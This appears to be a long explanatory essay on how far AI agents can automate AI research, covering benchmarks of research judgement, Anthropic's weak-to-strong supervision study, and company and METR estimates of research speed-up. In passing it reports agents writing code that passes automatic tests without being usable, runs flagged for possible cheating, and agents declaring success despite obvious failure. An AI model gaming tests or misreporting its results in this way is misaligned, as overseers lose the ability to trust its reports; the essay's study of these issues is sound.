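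The comparison is unfair in both directions. The companies that built the official versions had whole teams and far more than ten hours on one chip. But they had to make a model that could handle almost any request, whereas the agent only had to raise a model's score on a single benchmark. A model trained that way may be of little use for anything else.

Intology also ran a variant without the usual limits. Locus scored 51.6% using more than 4,000 hours on H100s, a powerful type of GPU, and its models together outperformed the official release of one of the small models, Qwen3-1.7B. Opus 4.8 scored 44.3% on the same variant. So agents can match an official release if they have enough compute, at least for a very small model. Clark expected an agent to pass the human score under the usual limits before the end of 2026.

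Some evidence suggests that this ability is useful outside benchmarks. Intology says Locus designed and trained a language model that Bubble, which sells app-building software, now uses in its product, with a 105-fold reduction in cost and fewer errors. One customer's success is weak evidence about AI research in general, but Bubble had a practical reason to care about the result.

### Research on alignment

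In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people. If AI systems become much more capable than their makers, people will have to train them without always being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

In the experimental version, a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the strong model only learns to copy the weak one, it will repeat the mistakes and perform about as well. But it may have learned enough during pretraining to do better, and the researcher's job is to find a training method that gets it to do so.

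The score depends on two reference points. The floor is how well the weak model does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The measure is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, which in this example would bring the model to 64.6%. Anthropic's agents recovered 97%, which would bring it to 79.4%, almost as good as training on correct answers.

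Clark says a researcher gave the agents a starting direction. The agents then proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and used the results to decide what to try next. According to Anthropic, the agents designed every experiment. People chose the problem and created the scoring rules.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers worked ordinary hours, they had about 80 hours between them, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The study doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work was worth more than an hour of a researcher's. But a company can run many agents at once, and few research teams could buy 800 hours of expert labour for $18,000.

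The bigger limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which Anthropic describes only briefly. The agents came close to a perfect score on the experiment that people had set up, but the problem it stood for remains unsolved. An agent that tries many methods and keeps the highest-scoring one may choose one that works only on the small models and data it was tested on. It will also tend to keep methods that scored well partly by luck. Human researchers face the same familiar risks when they test ideas on small models.

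### Why an automatic score makes such a difference

In most of these tests, a program can judge each attempt soon after the agent makes it, so the agent doesn't need especially good ideas. In Karpathy's two-day run, only about 3% of the changes helped. At that rate, a researcher who spent a day on each idea would need, on average, more than a month of working days to find one useful change. The agent could succeed despite so many failures because each one took only a few minutes of computing, and it could use the score to decide which changes to discard.

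This helps in the parts of AI research that work the same way, such as speeding up code or tuning the settings of a training method. It helps much less when one attempt takes weeks on thousands of chips, or when nobody can tell quickly whether the attempt succeeded. The pattern also has exceptions, such as PostTrainBench, where a program calculates the score but the best agent was still several points short of the human standard under the normal limits.

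Agents can also score well on a task without producing useful work. METR found in August 2025 that agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but wasn't ready for real use, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap remains. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

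*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from general benchmark results with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from an index of many benchmarks rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Naam also considers the objection that employees may give models tasks that nobody could complete. Still, benchmark tasks and everyday research could be equally hard only if the estimates were wrong by a very large factor.

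Outsiders have limited means of checking these results. Anthropic ran the training-code test and the supervision study on its own models. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but had access for only ten business days. METR wrote the summary for Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

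Automatically scored tests still need human judgement. A full time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and METR uses software and manual checks to flag possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which successes were real.

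## Can models choose research questions and judge results?

In nearly all the tests described so far, people chose the goal before the model started work. In a research group, somebody also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and later whether the results are real. Many sceptics and believers disagree about whether models can make these decisions well, though both can accept that models write and run experiments well. If models also chose well, a company could leave the research to them. Otherwise, every project needs a person to choose it and to notice when it isn't making progress, and research can go only as fast as those people can direct it.

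*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research judgement in language models, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to research ("picking what mountain to climb"), from tactical taste, which is choosing how to research it. Models have made clear progress on tactical decisions. There is much less evidence about strategic ones, and most of it weighs against expecting full automation soon.

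### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose what to try next, a decision researchers make many times a day. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

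Across 129 of these moments, Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher goes wrong at one decision in ten and makes a strong move at the other nine. A model that matched Mythos Preview's 64% on the wrong moves and the models' 20% on the strong ones would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Some of its other suggestions might still be as good as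 the researcher's.

The 20% figure makes the judge more believable, because a Claude that simply liked Claude's suggestions would have preferred them in both sets. The result gives some real support, from decisions in actual AI research, to the view that models' judgement will improve along with their other abilities. But a model that catches some of a person's mistakes is still only a good adviser, and a researcher had already chosen every problem in these sets.

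### Designing a series of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can plan a whole series of experiments. Its eight research problems covered subjects such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning existing models. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the resulting reports. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code, so a model couldn't do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip.

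Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked on the same problems through the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard, and Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to do as well:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours, for the same score

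If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of about 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration is mostly in how early a model reaches a good result.

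This is the best evidence that models are acquiring research judgement, but each problem came with a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. In real research, people often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and the human experts could see the score, so a fair comparison would be more favourable to the model.

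The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. If chance alone moves a score by a point, a researcher who skips this check will keep half-point gains that are due to luck and build later experiments on them.

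Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. The experts, like the better models, mostly combined published methods, so originality didn't separate good researchers from bad ones on problems of this size. It may matter more for ideas that take years to find, which a 40-hour test can't measure.

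The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested the two skills separately in political economy. They found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. AI research may differ, though it is hard to see why choosing questions would be much easier there.

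### Answering an open question

Many research questions come with no score. To test models on these, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced "shadow evaluations". They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper, having already spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

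They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the examples it was given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its use of the model and more for chips. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agent's persona paper a 2 and its table paper a 1, both clear rejections.

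The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to the ones the reviewers had started with. The agents did worse once those ideas began to fail. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on artificially altered data and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

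Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' drafts, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both still had more than half of their $3,000 at the end. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models can already run research projects, because the agents failed at the decisions a project leader has to make despite having plenty of resources and warning.

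Two papers are a very small sample, however, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They did repeat the table question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, and it made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving between hypotheses. It also found and used a real-world dataset, which was an improvement.

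A more serious limitation is the age of the models. Opus 4.8 scored only 0.84 on TasteVal, below the human experts, while Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as high. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A newer model might do better on the same questions, but it would also have to improve at recognising that a whole approach has failed, which TasteVal barely tests.

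Earlier attempts at autonomous research failed in related ways. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six AI agents take a machine-learning paper from idea to finished text. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra list six recurring problems, including poor judgment in designing experiments and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure.

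Kirgis and colleagues saw almost the opposite problem. Their agents readily gave up attractive claims and honestly reported negative results. That is better scientific conduct, but an agent that abandons a good idea after one weak experiment has misjudged the evidence as badly as one that treats a failure as a success.

### Telling good ideas from bad ones

A model that can't complete a research project might still be useful for choosing which projects to fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. The models had to predict which proposal that researcher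 preferred.

Other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, by the benchmark's estimate. Fable 5 was the best model, at 60%. Almost all the others did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten points, so the models are hard to rank. But if this kind of judgement came automatically with general ability, models this strong should have beaten chance comfortably.

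It is less clear what a good score would prove. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and apparently could not search the web.

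Some of the models' errors also look fixable. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, though the researchers had been told not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

*TASTE* shows that most models can't reproduce experienced researchers' preferences, but it also suggests that those preferences are an unreliable standard, at least when researchers form them quickly. If experts can barely agree on which ideas are good, a model may not need to be very good at choosing ideas to match their performance.

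Another way to test judgement is to compare a model's ideas with the research that followed. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a snapshot of the research literature from 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the work that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method avoids relying on ten people's opinions, but it would give a low score to a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued in 2026.

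### Can developers train judgement?

The main argument against quick progress is that good ideas, unlike working code, lack a verifiable reward. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D* points out that evidence that an idea is good is scarce and comes late. This evidence can also mislead, since a good idea may fail because of a bug and a bad one may succeed by luck.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with eight attempts at each of 10,000 research problems, or 80,000 attempts in total. At TasteVal's average cost of $282 per attempt, these would cost about $23 million, and a program could score them all. At the $3,000 that each shadow evaluation allowed for model use, they would cost up to $240 million, not including chips. A large developer might be able to spend that much, but it would have much more difficulty finding experts for 80,000 reviews, each of which can take days.

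Sceptics also argue that judgement rests on tacit knowledge, which people learn from years of projects and colleagues but can't fully put into words. If so, good written advice won't be enough. The experiments offer some support for this. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long to explore before committing to an approach, but the agents acknowledged such rules early on and later ignored them. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' past preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models often drew crude lessons from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

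Neither result shows that models can't learn judgement, because in both cases the models only read the guidance. Training changes a model's weights, and it has given models many other skills that nobody knew how to write down. Anthropic notes that AI systems have learned several things they failed at for a time, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and suggests that they might learn research taste too. Jaffe and Sherburn's results are consistent with this. The two researchers add that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general progress, in which case deliberate training could produce more.

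Developers can also reward a model's judgement without waiting years. A model can predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it, and a program can then check the prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have already closed half the gap between a naive guess, such as repeating the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the present rate, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. A researcher who could predict results that well would skip many useless experiments, but might still not know which experiments matter.

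A developer could also train models using rewards from AI reviewers. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, so models may be better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable reviewer could bring quick progress through reinforcement learning. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as accurate. *SoundnessBench* (2026) also found that models were persistently too optimistic when judging whether machine-learning proposals were methodologically sound. Training against an over-optimistic reviewer would teach a model to write proposals that only look sound.

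Anthropic concedes that more data and computing power might not give models the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. That might take a new idea as important as the transformer. The company thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving so far.

### Does AI research need much judgement?

Even if models never learn to choose good questions, people could keep choosing them. Anthropic argues that research could still accelerate, because most progress is incremental. It estimates that setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5% and AI did everything else, each researcher could in principle direct twenty times as much research as before.

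That share would probably not stay at 5%. When experiments become easy to set up, people think of more of them, and somebody has to choose which to run. Anthropic says its employees already have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Poor choices also waste chip time, which matters most when a single experiment needs thousands of chips.

How much this matters depends on how developers make progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended research like the two papers they chose, and how much on steadily improving things people already know how to measure. If it relies mostly on steady improvement, their rejected papers are little evidence of how fast a company can go, and a few good human decisions could provide enough work for a very large number of agents.

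## How much has AI sped up research inside the companies?

The largest AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much their own staff use AI, and the figures vary widely. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they did in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) credited an AI system with cutting the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The best available estimate of how much faster AI itself is improving comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and put the company's progress at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. These figures are not interchangeable, because a company can write far more code, and its staff can feel far more productive, without its models improving much faster.

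### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

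Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid anyone to do that, so the fixes made its system more reliable without saving four years of an engineer's time.

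Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent said they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio into 24.8 hours of agent time per human working day, spread over many agents at once and including those that other agents started. This isn't the same as each researcher gaining three colleagues, because an agent can spend an hour on something a person would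 do in ten minutes, or the reverse.

The median member of OpenAI's research staff used agents 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on the same kind of spending data. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that most of the rise to $600 came after late July and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

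OpenAI's data on how people use the agents are more informative. Over six months, researchers stepped in at least once on more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Naam's figures imply that around the start of September, OpenAI's models could complete employees' real tasks with 80% reliability only up to a length of about 12 minutes. Even so, the agents clearly saved people some effort. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

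AI generated 75% of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In one complicated migration, engineers and agents moved existing code to a new system six times faster than a year earlier. Google has not said how typical that project was.

Google DeepMind's best-documented savings come from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. The best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. With AlphaEvolve, speeding up a kernel takes days of automated work instead of weeks of expert effort. AlphaEvolve also produced a program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's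 data centres, and Google Cloud says this recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

These percentages look small beside Anthropic's eightfold increase, but they measure an actual result. A 1% cut shortens a 100-day training run by a day. The savings date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do. By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

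### How well can people judge their own speed-up?

Anthropic's fourfold estimate depends on its researchers knowing how long their work would have taken without AI, and people have badly misjudged this before. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. AI made them 20% slower (METR, 2026), but they thought it had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

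Coding agents have improved so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR tried to measure the effect again from August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but concluded the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers benefited most from AI, the trial would have underestimated how useful it was.

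Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders, asking separately about the speed of their work and its value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

AI can speed up researchers' tasks by more than it raises the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speed-up, but if the chart is worth no more to the project than an ordinary hour of work, the researcher has gained nothing. METR suspects that people often fill their time with tasks like this, which AI has made quick but which were never very important.

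Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents weren't a random sample. Most respondents did not work at frontier AI companies, whose staff may have better models and more money to run them.

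In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The later poll had more respondents, but *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects that outsiders can't tell what "four times" means. Redwood would rather track "serial labour acceleration", which is how much faster people would have to do everything, including thinking and reading, to achieve what they now achieve with AI. A fourfold gain in that sense would be much more significant than a fourfold gain on the tasks that AI does well.

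### Eight times the code without eight times the progress

Even a perfect measurement of how much faster people write code would not reveal how much faster they finish their research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share unchanged + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Writing code and setting up experiments take 60 of them, and AI does this part ten times faster, in 6 hours. The other 40 hours go on choosing the experiment, waiting for chips and discussing the results, and AI doesn't help with any of it. The project now takes 46 hours, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the first part took no time at all, the project would still take 40 hours, a speed-up of 2.5 times, so further improvements in coding would add little.

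If making AlphaEvolve's kernel 23% faster saved 1% of the training time, the kernel must have originally taken up only about 5% of that time. Even a kernel that ran instantly could not have saved more than that 5%.

But Amdahl's law alone doesn't explain how an engineer could produce eight times as much code. Suppose a project used to take an engineer 100 hours, half of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times faster and each project contains as much code as before, a project takes 55 hours, so the engineer completes about 1.8 times as many projects and writes about 1.8 times as much code. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if coding was half the work and everything else is a strict bottleneck, no speed-up in coding could more than double the amount of code.

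An engineer who produces eight times as much code must therefore be putting more of it into each project. Writing eight times the code at ten times the old speed takes 40 hours. That leaves 60 hours for everything else, enough to finish only 20% more projects. The true gain is probably larger, since some of the extra code is tests and analyses that make the projects better. Anthropic's engineers may also have spent more or less than half their time coding. But the example shows that code output can grow many times faster than research output.

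The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up can change too. Human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now also uses an automated reviewer. Researchers can also reorganise their work to do more of what AI has made faster, for example by trying five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which to build. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for one way of working, but a company can switch to another if it has enough chips.

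### The pace of AI progress itself

Counting improvements in the models avoids having to value each line of code. METR took this approach at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

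The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. Based on a discussion of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would therefore have been about 15 points a year.

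The forum post also raises a different explanation. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models larger than its Opus models, during this period. The new models may have brought a single jump in capability, which would make the average growth look faster than the continuing trend. METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change in the trend, but a jump followed by a more modest acceleration also fits the data well. The size of the acceleration depends on such choices:

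| Way of measuring | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers, METR | 1.4x |
| One jump and then a steeper trend, dprkay | 1.63x after the jump |

The result is smaller when it includes other developers, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how closely it tracks real-world ability. Benchmark scores would overstate how much research has sped up if progress on choosing good questions had not sped up as much.

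Anthropic's own estimate was similar. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly be above it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

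### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

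If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, roughly estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose capability used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from larger training runs and 5 from better methods. For it to rise by 20 while training runs grow at the same rate as before, better methods must contribute 15 points, three times as much as they used to.

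Cotra assumes that progress on finding better methods grows with the square root of researchers' labour multiplied by experimental compute, so tripling progress with the same chips would require nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's final estimate is that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, although the number could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar gain of twelvefold.

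That tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with METR's survey, in which the median respondent reported at most a twofold gain in value. It is also well above the gain reported in Anthropic's March poll. Models improved between those surveys and October, and Anthropic's researchers may get far more out of AI than most technical workers do. Alternatively, AI labour may not be responsible for most of the acceleration.

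Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experimental compute supplied much of the rest. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, since new ideas are worth little until someone can test them. METR's finding about training compute is compatible with this. In the example above, tripling progress on methods takes nine times the labour if the number of chips for experiments stays the same, but only three times if the company also triples the chips. Allowing for an increase in experimental compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

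Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because its agents could use it, one could reasonably attribute the resulting progress to AI, to the chips or to both. But the distinction matters for predicting whether research will keep speeding up. If AI labour caused nearly all of the acceleration, better models could speed up research further on the same chips. Anthropic would have to keep finding more chips if the acceleration also depended on a large increase in them.

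Data from OpenAI provide a partial check, because its models are not far behind Anthropic's. In November 2026 OpenAI published new data on its agent use, code, experiments and capability scores. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread (Grendel1209, 2026), agent use had risen by about 900% since July and the amount of code per contributor by about eight times, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because an acceleration as large as Anthropic's should have been visible at OpenAI too.

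The point has some force, because the number of experiments is a much better measure of research progress than the amount of code. But researchers could run the same number of experiments and learn more from each if agents catch bugs beforehand or analyse the results better. A shortage of chips could also limit how many experiments they run. In September OpenAI had reported that experiments per researcher were at a record high, but cautioned that its supply of compute had also grown. Its data therefore make it harder to believe that its researchers work ten times faster, but are compatible with a smaller speed-up.

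On current evidence, AI progress at Anthropic has probably sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. AI is likely a major cause, but its exact share is unknown. No comparable estimate exists for Google DeepMind. The 1.4x result suggests that the field as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has.

### A better measurement

METR (2026) pointed out in July that capability scores show an acceleration only after a finished model has the new capabilities. Explaining the acceleration also requires knowing how much human research and computing power contributed. It would help most if each large developer regularly published how much compute it needs to reach a fixed level of capability. It would also have to publish how many researchers it employed and how much compute they used for experiments. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Naam has called on Anthropic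 to match the detail of OpenAI's disclosures, although even those mainly cover how much people use agents.

Such a record would show whether research had sped up by more than extra staff and chips could explain. To find out how much of the remaining speedup was due to AI, a company could give a new model to half its teams, chosen at random, three months before the others. Delaying access is more practical than removing it, since few researchers would now agree to work without AI. Both halves would have the same number of chips, and the company would compare how much each half improved the efficiency of the company's models. METR's pilot experiment with two generations of Claude used the same idea on a single eight-hour task.

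The experiment would slow down half the teams, because they would spend three months with a worse model. Teams also share discoveries, which would make the better model's effect look smaller than it was. A less disruptive option, which METR recommends, is to ask managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, instead of asking employees how much faster they feel.

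## When would faster research keep accelerating on its own?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this does not mean that the process can keep itself going. A company can double its pace once and then stay there, or the extra speed can come from new staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues modelled what self-sustaining acceleration would require. Their result, based on the rough numbers available, suggests that AI does not yet help research enough for this to happen, though the gap seems to be closing.

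### Ideas get harder to find

The model builds on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, how much researchers improve a technology in a year depends on how much research they do and how advanced the technology already is. Earlier discoveries can make new ones easier, as the invention of a better microscope does, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find.

Take A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, both starting at 1, and suppose that

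improvement per year = √(A × R)

If R stays at 1, the researchers are adding 2 a year when efficiency reaches 4, twice as much as at the start. But 2 is only half of 4, so the growth rate has fallen from 100% a year to 50%. When efficiency reaches 16, they add 4 a year and growth is down to 25%. To keep growth at 100% when efficiency is 4, the company needs R to be 4 as well, because √(4 × 4) = 4. In this example, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

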